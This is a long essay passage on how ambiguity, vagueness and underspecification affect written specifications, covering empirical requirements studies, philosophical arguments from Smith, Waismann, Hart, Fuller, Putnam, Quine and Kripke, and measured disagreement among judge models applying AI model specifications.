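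A wrong reading can also spread to whatever people build on the formulas. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the machine must do in particular situations, and the solver checked the answers against the formulas. The model got 55.4% correct without feedback, 80.0% with feedback listing the requirements its answer had violated, and 98.5% when the feedback also included a counterexample. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the formulas, so if a formula expresses the wrong reading, the same feedback will steer the model toward answers that repeat the mistake.

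### Measuring how much a specification determines

In August 2026, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, used agreement between models to study a whole specification. They start from the decisions that a programmer has to make, such as which data type to use for a column of numbers. A specification *determines* a decision if any two programs that follow the specification must make it the same way. The specification's *determinacy* is the share of decisions it determines:

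det(S) = determined decisions / all decisions

If there are ten decisions and the specification determines eight, its determinacy is 80%. Nobody can examine every program that follows a specification, so Grynets and colleagues estimated determinacy by giving the specification to several language models and measuring how often their decisions matched. As a control, they also gave the models the same tasks without the specification, because models might make the same decisions by default.

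The specification had 18 documents about moving a database from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The main test used 75 pieces of database code. A separate test compared the data produced by the translated code with data from a live Oracle database.

| Measure | Without specification | With specification |
|---|---|---|
| Code that loaded without errors, two models | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Agreement among three models | 83.1% | 83.8% |
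| Data checks that matched Oracle | 19 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

The specification made the code much more likely to load, but it had almost no effect on agreement and none on the number of correct results. Across repeated runs of the same experiment on 25 pieces of code, the measured effect on agreement typically varied by about 14 percentage points, so a change of 0.7 points means very little. The improvement in loading was large enough to stand out from this variation.

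Agreement was high without the specification because the models had already learned the usual conventions. For example, they used the same error codes every time, with or without instructions. Someone who saw only the results with the specification might have credited the specification for the agreement.

Models can also agree by ignoring the same rule. Grynets and colleagues had recorded one revision of the specification as a success because the models disagreed less afterwards, but they then found that compliance with the rule in question had fallen from 57% to 50% for one model and from 20% to 3% for the other. Following a rule could also cause problems, as when an example in the specification led the models to write ten invalid declarations. They wrote none without it.

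The position of a rule may also matter. The models followed one rule 23% of the time when it appeared in a paragraph at the end of a document, 42% when the same words appeared in the main table of decisions, and 34% when they appeared in both places. But one model accounted for nearly all of this effect, and in the earlier revision, compliance was lower after a rule was moved into the main table. It is too early to base much advice on these results.

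Models are also unusually likely to agree about database migration without instructions, because there are established ways to do it. A company's own definition of "permission" has no such convention, so a specification might make more difference there. The study can't settle that, because it covered only one specification, written for a fictional company. It does show that agreement between models needs to be compared with how much they would have agreed anyway, and VERIMED's test of the rewritten requirements doesn't include that comparison.

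### How much harm ambiguous requirements do

This checking is worthwhile only if ambiguity causes expensive mistakes. The few studies that have looked for such mistakes in real projects found surprisingly few, although Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warned that unnoticed disagreements between customers and developers can lead to disastrous software failures.

De Bruijn and Dekkers examined a failed project to build a large data-processing system. The project had taken about 21 person-years of work and was cancelled in 2009 after testers found more than 100 serious problems. The contractor thought ambiguous requirements had caused many of these problems. To test this, three experienced professionals with no knowledge of the project independently wrote down what they took each of 102 requirements to mean. They interpreted 66 of the requirements in more than one way.

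De Bruijn and Dekkers then traced the causes of 40 blocking or urgent problems, including five they had chosen because ambiguity seemed a likely cause. They blamed ambiguity for only one. That problem came from a requirement to process batches of data within a "reasonable time frame", which is vague rather than ambiguous in the strict sense. Improving the speed took about 550 hours, roughly 2% of the project's overrun in hours.

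The contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear and held workshops with the customer to discuss them. The workshops took 180 hours and probably prevented many mistakes. The result might have been different if the document had looked clear and nobody had asked questions.

The study also defined harm from ambiguity narrowly. A problem counted only if the software satisfied one valid interpretation, the testers rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. De Bruijn and Dekkers attributed 27 of the 40 problems to incorrect implementation, but they re-examined 13 of these and found that nine had no corresponding requirement. They had already classified another five problems as missing requirements. Underspecification may therefore have done much more harm than ambiguity.

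They also rewrote five of the ambiguous requirements, which took half a day and nearly doubled their average length. Reviewers then agreed on the meaning of four. The fifth still contained a vague word, and making it precise would have forced the contractor to use a particular solution when the customer wanted to leave that open. As with VERIMED, nobody checked whether the new sentences expressed what the customer wanted.

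A small random sample could easily miss a rare ambiguity that causes a disaster, so Daniel Berry, co-author of the handbook that describes the water-tank failure, worked with Cristina Ribeiro on a more targeted search. In *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (2016), Ribeiro looked for what she called *persistent ambiguities*, which people tend not to notice and so never discuss. A misplaced "only" is a typical source. "The system only sends alerts to managers" could mean that nobody else gets alerts or that managers get nothing except alerts.

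Ribeiro searched three specifications from one company and found, on average, about one persistent ambiguity every 15 pages. She then asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the ones that seemed most likely to cause harm. None had caused expensive damage, apparently because the engineers on each project had all understood them the same way. She concluded that the cheapest approach for these projects would have been not to look for persistent ambiguities at all.

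*The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020) argues that serious inspection and discussion can bring everyone to the same interpretation, even of sentences they never consciously discuss. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The company studied was known for taking requirements seriously, and its chief engineers had time to review only a few ambiguities and may not have known about every misunderstanding on their teams. Ribeiro and Berry still think searching for persistent ambiguities could be worthwhile, and Ribeiro's thesis singles out systems whose failure could kill people.

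### When a language model is the reader

The people in these studies were protected against ambiguity because they could ask what a requirement meant and shared enough background to make the same assumptions. Language models' agreement without a specification suggests that they also share some background, but they may share assumptions with each other that the person who wrote a rule doesn't hold. They also ask what a requirement means much less often, since the models that Su and Cardie tested rarely asked for clarification when their task was simply to answer.

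*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) suggests that leaving details unstated can cause problems when a model writes the code. The experiment asked 72 programmers to write a short program with ChatGPT-4o. One task was to find free meeting times within "typical working hours", without being told which hours those were. One group could start immediately, a second first filled in a simple template covering the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints, and a third filled in a more detailed template that also asked for forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and rules for choosing between equally good answers.

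Programs failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 hidden tests without a template, 19.7 with the simple one and 11.4 with the detailed one. The detailed template cut failures by 47%, and the simple one by 9%. People without a template overestimated how many tests their programs would pass by about 23 percentage points.

These results mostly concern underspecification rather than sentences with several readings. The detailed template also asked about the kinds of behaviour that the hidden tests checked. Filling it in may have made people think harder about the task, regardless of how the model used the text. After adjustment for other factors and multiple comparisons, the detailed template's advantage over no template was no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT-4o is also far behind current models.

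In a much larger study, *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) found that wording had little influence on whether an AI agent succeeded. They analysed 45,769 programming tasks attempted by one agent and tried to predict which ones it could solve, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features of the wording, such as pronouns with several possible referents, gave a score of 0.599. Features of the existing code and the required change gave 0.861, and adding the wording features raised this only to 0.863.

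Wording mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty, where at least one wording feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of tasks, compared with 27% of easy tasks and 7% of hard ones. The features measure conditions that can produce ambiguity, not ambiguity itself. A sentence with three pronouns may be clear, and the features would not flag "permission" as a problem.

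A coding agent can also inspect the existing program to work out what an unclear request probably means, and it can run tests to catch some mistakes. A judge model deciding whether an answer is "harmful" usually has to rely mainly on the written rule and the answer. The reassuring results from software projects therefore apply only partly to AI training. They depended on people who knew the document was unclear, discussed it, or had worked together long enough to understand it the same way. Developers can recreate some of this by testing a rule on cases where its possible readings lead to different decisions and asking the rule's author to decide those cases before training begins.

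## Why some uncertainty of meaning survives every notation

Testing a rule on sample cases settles only the disagreements that someone thought to test. Philosophers have several arguments that some uncertainty would remain however long the writer kept testing and whatever notation they used. Some of these arguments identify ways a particular specification could go wrong. Others, if they work, apply to every sentence ever written, so they are less useful to someone writing a specification.

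### The regress of definitions

If a rule about files defines "modify" as "change the stored contents of", a reader can ask what "stored contents" covers, and can ask the same about any answer. The argument from here to a limit on every notation is short:

1. A definition explains a term by using other terms.
2. Nobody can finish an endless chain of definitions, and a circular one doesn't help a reader who knows none of the words in it.
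3. So every usable set of definitions leaves some terms undefined. These are its primitives.
4. The rules of the notation don't connect the primitives with anything, so something outside the notation has to.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis (1984) gives the example of a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes. The name refers to someone because the words in the description already have meanings. Lewis points out that this method can give meanings to new words only if other words already have them, so it can't explain how the first words got theirs.

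One reply is to define all the terms at once, by stating axioms and letting the primitive terms mean anything that makes the axioms true. This suits pure mathematics. The mathematician David Hilbert remarked that one should be able to replace the points, lines and planes of geometry with tables, chairs and beer mugs, since the theorems hold for anything that satisfies the axioms. But a rule about files would be useless if it could be about something else instead.

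A better reply is that people learn most words without definitions. They learn "cat" from examples and corrections, and then agree about nearly every cat they meet. The regress shows that primitives need support from outside the notation, but that support need not be weak.

The argument mainly helps specification writers decide when to stop defining terms. A definition is worth adding if readers apply its words more consistently than the term it defines. For example, defining "modify" in terms of "stored contents" would probably help engineers who disagree about what counts as modifying a file, but defining "file" as "a persistent information object" probably wouldn't.

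### The gap between model and world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen, and it was reflecting the station's radar. Nobody launched a counter-attack, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks whether a mathematical proof that the system was correct would have prevented the false alarm. His answer is no, for reasons that apply to every such proof:

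1. Programmers write a program and its specification in terms of a model, a simplified picture of the world that leaves most things out.
2. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.
3. No step of the proof compares the model with the world.
4. The system nevertheless acts in the world, which includes everything that the model leaves out.

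A system can do the wrong thing even though its proof of correctness is sound. If the designers' model includes missiles and radar echoes but not the moon, the proof won't reveal the omission. Smith thinks calling such proofs "correctness" is somewhere between misleading and immoral. He suggests "relative consistency" instead, because the proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree.

A specification can also fail to express what its author wants. In one of Smith's examples, a program must split a number C into two factors:

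- The specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies it.
- The author adds that neither A nor B may be 1. The program returns −1 and −14, which satisfies the new version.

The author could then require whole numbers greater than 1. That excludes both bad answers, but it also makes the specification impossible to satisfy when C is a prime such as 7, so the author has to decide what the program should do in that case.

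A specification can give exact numbers and still fail to capture what its writer meant. Smith also imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract that requires an internal temperature of 3 to 6°C, at most 200 watts of power and a volume of half a cubic metre. The contract is too loose, because a cold plastic bag might satisfy it, and so might a machine that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. It is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will break the temperature rule if its owner unplugs it or runs a toaster inside it. Contract writers rely on common sense to cover such cases, and Smith doubts that anyone could write them all down.

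None of these specifications is ambiguous in the strict sense, since "A × B = C" and a limit of 200 watts each have one meaning. The remaining uncertainty is about how the symbols relate to the things the author cares about, and better notation doesn't reduce it.

Designers can improve the model, but each repair deals with an omission that somebody has found. They can add the moon and include a measure of the model's own uncertainty, as supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose. Smith accepts that trying to prove a program correct often reveals simple mistakes, because it forces people to state their model in full. But running more simulations won't necessarily find the remaining omissions, since a simulation also uses a model and may leave out the same things.

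People discover a specification's false assumptions about the world by using the system. Smith describes traffic lights that detect cars by their metal and so miss some bicycles. A cyclist stuck at a red light learns of the problem within minutes. Smith notes that people generally trust programs because they have worked for a long time where they are needed, with some room to fail. A missile-warning system has much less room to fail. A specification's author can at least list the assumptions about the world separately from the requirements, arrange for someone to check them in use, and let people override the system when an assumption turns out to be false.

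### Heaps and thresholds

Vagueness causes trouble even when the model contains everything that matters. The puzzle of the heap, which Frege discussed, is known as the *sorites* paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. With grains of sand, it runs as follows:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand, piled up, make a heap.
2. For any number *n*, if *n* grains make a heap, so do *n* − 1.
3. Therefore, after 9,999 steps, one grain makes a heap.

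Both premises look true, but the conclusion is plainly false. A specification can avoid the paradox with a numerical threshold. If a heap is a pile of at least 1,000 grains, premise 2 fails when *n* is 1,000. It holds at the other 9,998 steps, but the conclusion follows only if it holds at all 9,999.

If a heap is defined as at least 1,000 grains, the choice of 1,000 over 900 is arbitrary, and the definition separates piles of 999 and 1,000 grains although nobody could tell them apart by looking. Two people may also disagree about whether a damp clump counts as one grain or several. That disagreement is usually much smaller than the original one about what counts as a heap, so thresholds are still useful. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model.

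A threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a company allows "minor" changes to approved files without permission, and defines "minor" as fewer than 20 characters. Someone could replace a whole document 19 characters at a time and comply at every step. Leaving "minor" undefined would work better in this case, because most readers would not call the result minor.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with premise 2 when nobody has set a threshold. Timothy Williamson argues that "heap" already has an exact boundary that we can't discover. If he is right, vagueness is a kind of ignorance, but a writer still can't use a boundary that nobody can find. Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a vague word has a range of acceptable boundaries, and that a sentence is true only if it is true for every boundary in that range. If the acceptable boundaries for "heap" run from 500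 to 2,000 grains, then 5,000 grains make a heap, 100 don't, and for 1,000 there is no answer. Premise 2 is false for every acceptable boundary, although where it fails depends on the boundary.

Fine's idea suggests using two thresholds in practice. A company could allow changes below the lower one, forbid those above the upper one, and refer the rest to a person. Both thresholds are still arbitrary, but the company now asks someone about a change just above the lower one instead of refusing it.

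### Waismann's open texture

A threshold helps only with the kind of case its author had in mind. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher and former member of the Vienna Circle, argued that new kinds of case can always arise. He called this possibility *open texture*, and *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) traces the idea's first appearance to his 1945 article "Verifiability". His examples included a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Someone who uses the words "cat" and "gold" correctly may not know whether they apply in these cases.

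As Margalit summarises the reasoning in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we can't foresee them all. Waismann used this point against the view that a sentence has meaning only if observations could conclusively verify it. If we can't say in advance everything that would count against "this is gold", no finite set of tests can establish it beyond doubt.

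Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. Ogleznev, in *The "Open Texture" of Empirical Concepts and Linguistic Anti-Reductionism of Friedrich Waismann*, describes open texture as the possibility of vagueness and concludes that a writer can remove vagueness but not open texture. For example, a town council can decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but it can't rule on a machine that nobody has imagined.

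The strongest objection is that an exact definition divides all cases, including unimagined ones. If a vehicle is "a machine with wheels and a motor that weighs more than 50 kg", then everything in the universe either fits the definition or doesn't. A formal definition has the same structure:

∀x (Vehicle(x) ↔ (Wheels(x) ∧ Motor(x) ∧ Over50kg(x)))

In any interpretation, this formula gives a definite answer for every object, and classical logic leaves no third possibility.

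An unforeseen case can still cause trouble for a definition in two ways. First, it may be unclear whether one of the defining terms applies. If a machine rolls on a single flexible sphere, people will disagree about whether it has wheels. Second, the definition may apply clearly but give an answer that its writers would reject. If vehicles are defined as having wheels, a heavy passenger drone that skims over the grass isn't a vehicle, so a ban on vehicles in the park doesn't cover it. The definition's meaning is certain in that case, but it can't settle whether to keep the definition.

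The word "mother" shows how this happens. Until the 1980s, the woman who gave birth to a child was always the woman whose egg it came from. A lawyer could have defined "mother" by either fact, and both definitions would have identified the same woman in every case. Then doctors began to implant embryos from donated eggs, and the choice of definition determined who a child's legal mother was. More careful drafting would not have helped much, since the drafter had no reason to think that the two facts could be true of different women.

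Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The gold example seems open to this objection, since a chemist who finds the strange radiation may not know yet whether the substance is gold, and more research could settle it. But the objection doesn't apply to every case, because no research would settle which woman "mother" had meant all along.

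A writer can reduce the damage from this uncertainty by naming a person or body to decide new cases and by setting a date to review the definitions. Recording why a rule covers some cases and not others also helps whoever decides the new ones.

### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) set out one side of the best-known argument about whether a rule's purpose should guide its readers. He considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning", or people couldn't use it to make rules, and that it also has a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In his view, judges apply the word directly to core cases and need to consider what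 the rule ought to achieve only in the penumbra.

Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that readers consider purpose even in plain cases. He asked what Hart would say if some local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The word "vehicle" seems clear until someone describes an odd enough case, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* might lead one to expect.

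 That article covers a much stranger doubt, about whether anyone means addition by "plus", but the method is similar.

Fuller's argument is more practical than that of the encyclopedia's sceptic. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller accepted that rules have a penumbra of unclear cases but rejected the idea that language alone determines a core of clear ones. In Fuller's view, a noisy car seems an easy case for a rule against vehicles in the park only because it would defeat any purpose the rule is likely to have, whether that is keeping the park quiet or protecting pedestrians.

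Some further cases show how much depends on which purpose a reader assumes:

| Case | Ordinary meaning of "vehicle" | If the purpose is quiet | If the purpose is safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy car | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Silent electric car | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Truck on a pedestal | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Loud portable stereo | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

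Fuller's other example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow but hadn't fallen asleep yet. Only the passenger slept, but the law seems aimed at the man with the pillow. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined that man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law.

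Hart has a fair answer to part of this. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), he thought critics of his kind of view exaggerated how unclear the law is, since some doubtful applications don't make most applications doubtful. One can also accept that the truck is a vehicle and say that the rule is clear but gives a silly result. Fuller's example would then be a reason to make an exception to the rule, and wouldn't show that the meaning of "vehicle" is unclear.

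The dispute matters to a writer whichever side is right, because the park keeper still has to decide about the truck. Stating the rule's purpose helps with such cases but creates other unclear ones, such as the stereo. The writer should therefore also say whether the wording or the purpose prevails when they conflict. If the penalty is a small fine, it may be best to follow the purpose. Where people need to know in advance exactly what the rule forbids, there is a good case for following the wording.

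### Unintended models

A theorem of logic has led some philosophers to question even whether "vehicle" refers to vehicles, which Hart and Fuller took for granted. In logic, a *model* of a theory is an interpretation that makes all its axioms true, which is a different sense of the word from Smith's. The model's *domain* is the collection of things that ∀ and ∃ range over. A collection is *countable* if someone could in principle number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The whole numbers are countable, but the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, which include every endless decimal, are not.

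The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem concerns first-order theories, in which ∀ and ∃ range only over individual things. Suber's *The Löwenheim-Skolem Theorem* states that if such a theory has a model, it has a model with a countable domain. The axioms of set theory imply that the real numbers are uncountable. Yet if set theory has any model, it has a countable one, in which the collection that serves as the real numbers is also countable.

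The logician Thoralf Skolem explained in 1922 why this is not a contradiction. A set is "uncountable" if no numbering of its members exists, and that is true inside the small model because the numbering lies outside the model's domain. So the axioms can be true even when "uncountable" doesn't have the meaning that mathematicians intend.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, extended the problem from sets to everything. His argument has roughly these steps:

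1. Unless the mind has some mysterious power to grasp things directly, only our theories and our observations can fix what our words refer to.
2. Any consistent theory that agrees with all our observations has many models that also agree with them.
3. So theories and observations don't fix what our words refer to.

Putnam mentions an interpretation that swaps cats and dogs. A world containing only one cat and one dog, in which the dog chases the cat, shows how this works.

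| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | The cat | The dog |
| Rex | The dog | The cat |
| Cat | Applies to the cat | Applies to the dog |
| Dog | Applies to the dog | Applies to the cat |
| Chases | Applies to the pair (dog, cat) | Applies to the pair (cat, dog) |

Cat(Tom), Dog(Rex) and Chases(Rex, Tom) are true on both interpretations. Any other formula that is true on one is also true on the other, because the changes cancel out. More axioms can't exclude the swap without also excluding the intended interpretation. Lewis points out that Putnam's argument relies mainly on this simple trick, and that the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem adds little to it.

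Many philosophers would reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answers that a theory about causes is just more theory, because the word "causes" also needs an interpretation, which we can adjust along with the interpretations of the other words.

Lewis thinks this misses the point. If reference depends on causes, an interpretation has to fit the actual causes, not just make a sentence about causes true. Lewis himself prefers a different constraint. He holds that some classes of things are more natural than others, and that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between using natural classes and making our theories true. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, observes that this solution requires a real division between natural and arbitrary classes, which not every philosopher will grant.

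Lewis's distinction between stating a constraint and meeting it seems right whether or not natural classes exist. Like Lewis, Putnam doesn't believe that "cat" might really mean dogs. He concludes that it was a mistake to imagine that a language could still need an interpretation when its use is complete: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can."

For someone writing a specification, unintended models of a more ordinary kind are the real concern. Suppose a company wants authority over files to pass from the owner by delegation, and writes:

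∀x (Authority(x) ↔ (Owner(x) ∨ ∃y (Authority(y) ∧ Delegates(y, x))))

Ana is the owner and has delegated to nobody, while Ben and Cal have delegated to each other. The formula is true if neither Ben nor Cal has authority, but it is also true if both do, since each can then claim to have received it from the other. The author surely didn't want the second case, which a solver can find and the author can exclude by allowing people to delegate only to someone of lower rank. No similar rule would stop "Delegates" from referring to something other than delegation, but the way people use the word at work already prevents that.

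### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, reached a similar conclusion about reference by thinking about translation. A linguist visits people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word on other occasions and finds that speakers agree to it exactly when an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit". The argument continues:

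1. The only evidence for a translation is how people are disposed to speak and respond in observable circumstances.
2. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a brief stage in a rabbit's life and an undetached part of a rabbit.
3. So the evidence about when people say "Gavagai" can't show which of these the word refers to.
4. Further questions don't settle it, because the linguist has to translate those too.

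Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could point twice and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes would rule out rabbit stages, which are brief, only if the linguist had translated "the same" correctly. The speaker's words might instead mean "belongs to the same animal as", in which case "rabbit stage" still fits. Quine concludes that translation manuals could fit all the evidence and yet conflict with one another. He thinks this also holds within a single language, so it applies to two English speakers as well.

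On Quine's account, some meanings are more uncertain than others. Whole sentences closely tied to observation translate fairly well, and so do some logical words. If adding a word to a sentence makes speakers who agreed with it disagree, and those who disagreed agree, the word means "not". He gives similar tests for "and" and "or", but not for "all" or "is the same as", whose translations depend on how the linguist translates everything else.

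Quine's rival translation manuals all fit the behaviour of people who hunt, cook and count rabbits together, so he could accept the usual reply that such people have no trouble understanding each other. Lewis's natural classes don't clearly help either, because he admits that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts may be hardly less natural than rabbits. A more modest reply is that a difference that never shows up in what people do can't cause a dispute that matters to them. For example, two engineers whose manuals for "file" differ only in this way will protect the same files on the same days.

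### Plus and quus

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out an argument that Saul Kripke found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein and published in 1982. It starts from arithmetic, where rules seem as exact as they can be. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant *quus*, a function defined as follows:

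- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

On that hypothesis the right answer is 5. It sounds absurd, but all of the person's earlier answers fit quus as well as plus. The sceptic's argument is that:

1. If the person meant plus, some fact about them made it so.
2. That fact must also determine which answers are correct in cases they have never considered.
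3. No fact about their behaviour, mind or social life does both.
4. So there is no fact that they meant plus.

A formal definition doesn't answer the sceptic. Let S(y) be the next number after y. Logicians define addition by two rules, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), for all x and y. Quus breaks the second rule. Since 10 quus 56 is 66, the rule requires 10 quus 57 to be 67, but it is 5. So the definition excludes quus if "all" means every number. The sceptic will ask what fact about the person makes "all" mean that, rather than every number up to some limit they have never reached.

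The most natural reply is that the person was *disposed* to say 125, even before anyone asked. Kripke raises three difficulties. Our dispositions are finite, and some numbers are too long to add in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and those answers don't become correct. Finally, what someone is disposed to say doesn't determine what they should say under the rule. One could appeal instead to what the person would say with unlimited time and no mistakes, but identifying a mistake seems to require already knowing that they meant plus.

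Kripke's Wittgenstein replies that we may say someone means plus if their answers agree with ours often enough and the community can correct them when they don't. This describes well how teachers decide that a child has learned to add, but it doesn't supply the missing fact, since a community has also considered only finitely many sums. Wright (1984) similarly argues that if we want meaning to be fully objective, a community does no better than a lone speaker.

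Even so, the practice works, and people doing everyday arithmetic don't turn out to mean quus when they say "plus". The lesson for a writer is milder than the sceptic's. A list of examples fits many general rules, so it is worth stating the intended rule as well.

### How much each argument matters in practice

An argument is useful to a writer if it gives a reason to prefer one draft to another. By that standard, the gap between model and world and open texture matter most. Both can lead a system or an official to do the wrong thing in a particular case, and some specifications are much more exposed than others. Smith notes that warehouse inventories and flight paths are easier to model than negotiations or anything else that depends on what people intend. I would put the gap first, because

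 it covers things that already exist and that someone could have checked, such as the moon. Open texture concerns cases that don't exist yet, so a writer can prepare for them only in general terms.

Vagueness ranks next. It causes more everyday disputes than either, but a writer who knows about a borderline case can deal with it by drawing a somewhat arbitrary line. The regress of definitions ranks below vagueness because it shows only that definitions must stop somewhere, and people often agree well enough about the terms left undefined.

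Putnam's, Quine's and Kripke's arguments reach the most radical conclusions, but they apply equally to English and to logic. If "rabbit" might refer to rabbit stages, so might the symbol Rabbit(x), and if "plus" might mean quus, so might "+". The arguments therefore give no reason to choose a formal notation or to reject one. They do count against the claim that a notation's meaning could be fixed entirely without the people who use it.

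### What Gödel's theorems don't show

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, are about what a system of axioms can prove, though people sometimes cite them as proof that no formal language can be free of ambiguity. The first theorem is that if a system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list, its language contains a sentence that the system can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

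A sentence can be impossible to prove from certain axioms and still have only one meaning. Gödel's own example is a statement about whole numbers, built from exactly defined operations. It can be parsed in only one way. Given the usual interpretation of the arithmetical symbols, it is either true or false, and it is true if the axioms are consistent. Similarly, mathematicians understood what Fermat's last theorem meant for more than 350 years before anyone proved it.

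The theorems also don't apply to every formal language. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms, and a program can decide every sentence in it. A program can also decide whether a given formula of linear temporal logic, such as G(alert → F review), is true in every possible trace.

Gödel's theorems have one real connection with uncertainty of meaning. If a first-order system can neither prove nor disprove a sentence, the sentence is true in some of the system's models and false in others. Putnam argues that if only axioms and observations fix what we mean, then a sentence of set theory that they leave undecided has no definite truth value. His conclusion depends on that premise, which Gödel's theorems don't establish. Someone who thinks we have a definite idea of the whole numbers can accept both theorems and still hold that every sentence of arithmetic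 is either true or false.

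## Disagreement over the written rules for AI models

In Constitutional AI, the judge model chooses between answers by applying a principle drawn at random from a list, and its choices become the training signal, so a disputed reading of a principle leads to inconsistent training. Suppose the principle is "minimize harm" and the judge is comparing a blunt answer with a gentle one, after a user asked for a frank opinion of a poem. A judge that counts hurt feelings as harm will choose the gentle answer, while a judge that counts only physical harm may choose the blunt one because it is more useful. If a single judge model switches between these readings, some of its verdicts train the model towards gentleness and others towards bluntness. The trained model ends up with a mixture of the two readings, in proportions that no one chose and that depend on how often the judge happened to use each.

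Two studies from the autumn of 2025 measured how often judge models disagree about written rules.

### Three judges of OpenAI's specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for requests that force a model to choose between two values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write a request for each pair that set the two values against each other. They also had each request rewritten so that the user already leaned towards one value, which makes a neutral answer harder. In one example, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

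This produced over 300,000 distinct scenarios, which twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. For each of the two values, a language model wrote a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it), and each answer was scored on both scales. The disagreement in a scenario is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever scale gives the larger result. If six models score 5 and six score 2, every score is 1.5 away from the mean of 3.5, so the standard deviation is 1.5. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models disagreed substantially.

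Disagreement between different companies' models is weak evidence about any one specification, since each company trains its models differently. The more useful test checks five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which was then the only detailed public one. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the whole specification, a request and an answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. In the table, an answer fails if most judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column covers 1,000 scenarios.

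| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

As expected, at least one answer fails more often when the answers differ more. The bottom row shows that cases where all five answers failed were also almost five times as common when the models answered in very different ways. This is more surprising, because one would expect such varied answers to include at least one acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification itself often has a problem in these cases.

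Part of the increase is probably because models disagree more about harder requests and also fail them more often. But that can't explain all of it. If the five models failed equally often and independently, a 17.9% chance of all five passing would mean that each failed about 29% of the time. All five would then fail together in only about 0.2% of scenarios, but the actual figure is 5.1%. So the failures have some common cause, which could be a fault in the specification, but could also be the similar training that one company gave all five models, or a habit that the judges share.

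The judges also often disagreed with each other. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of the answers and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%.

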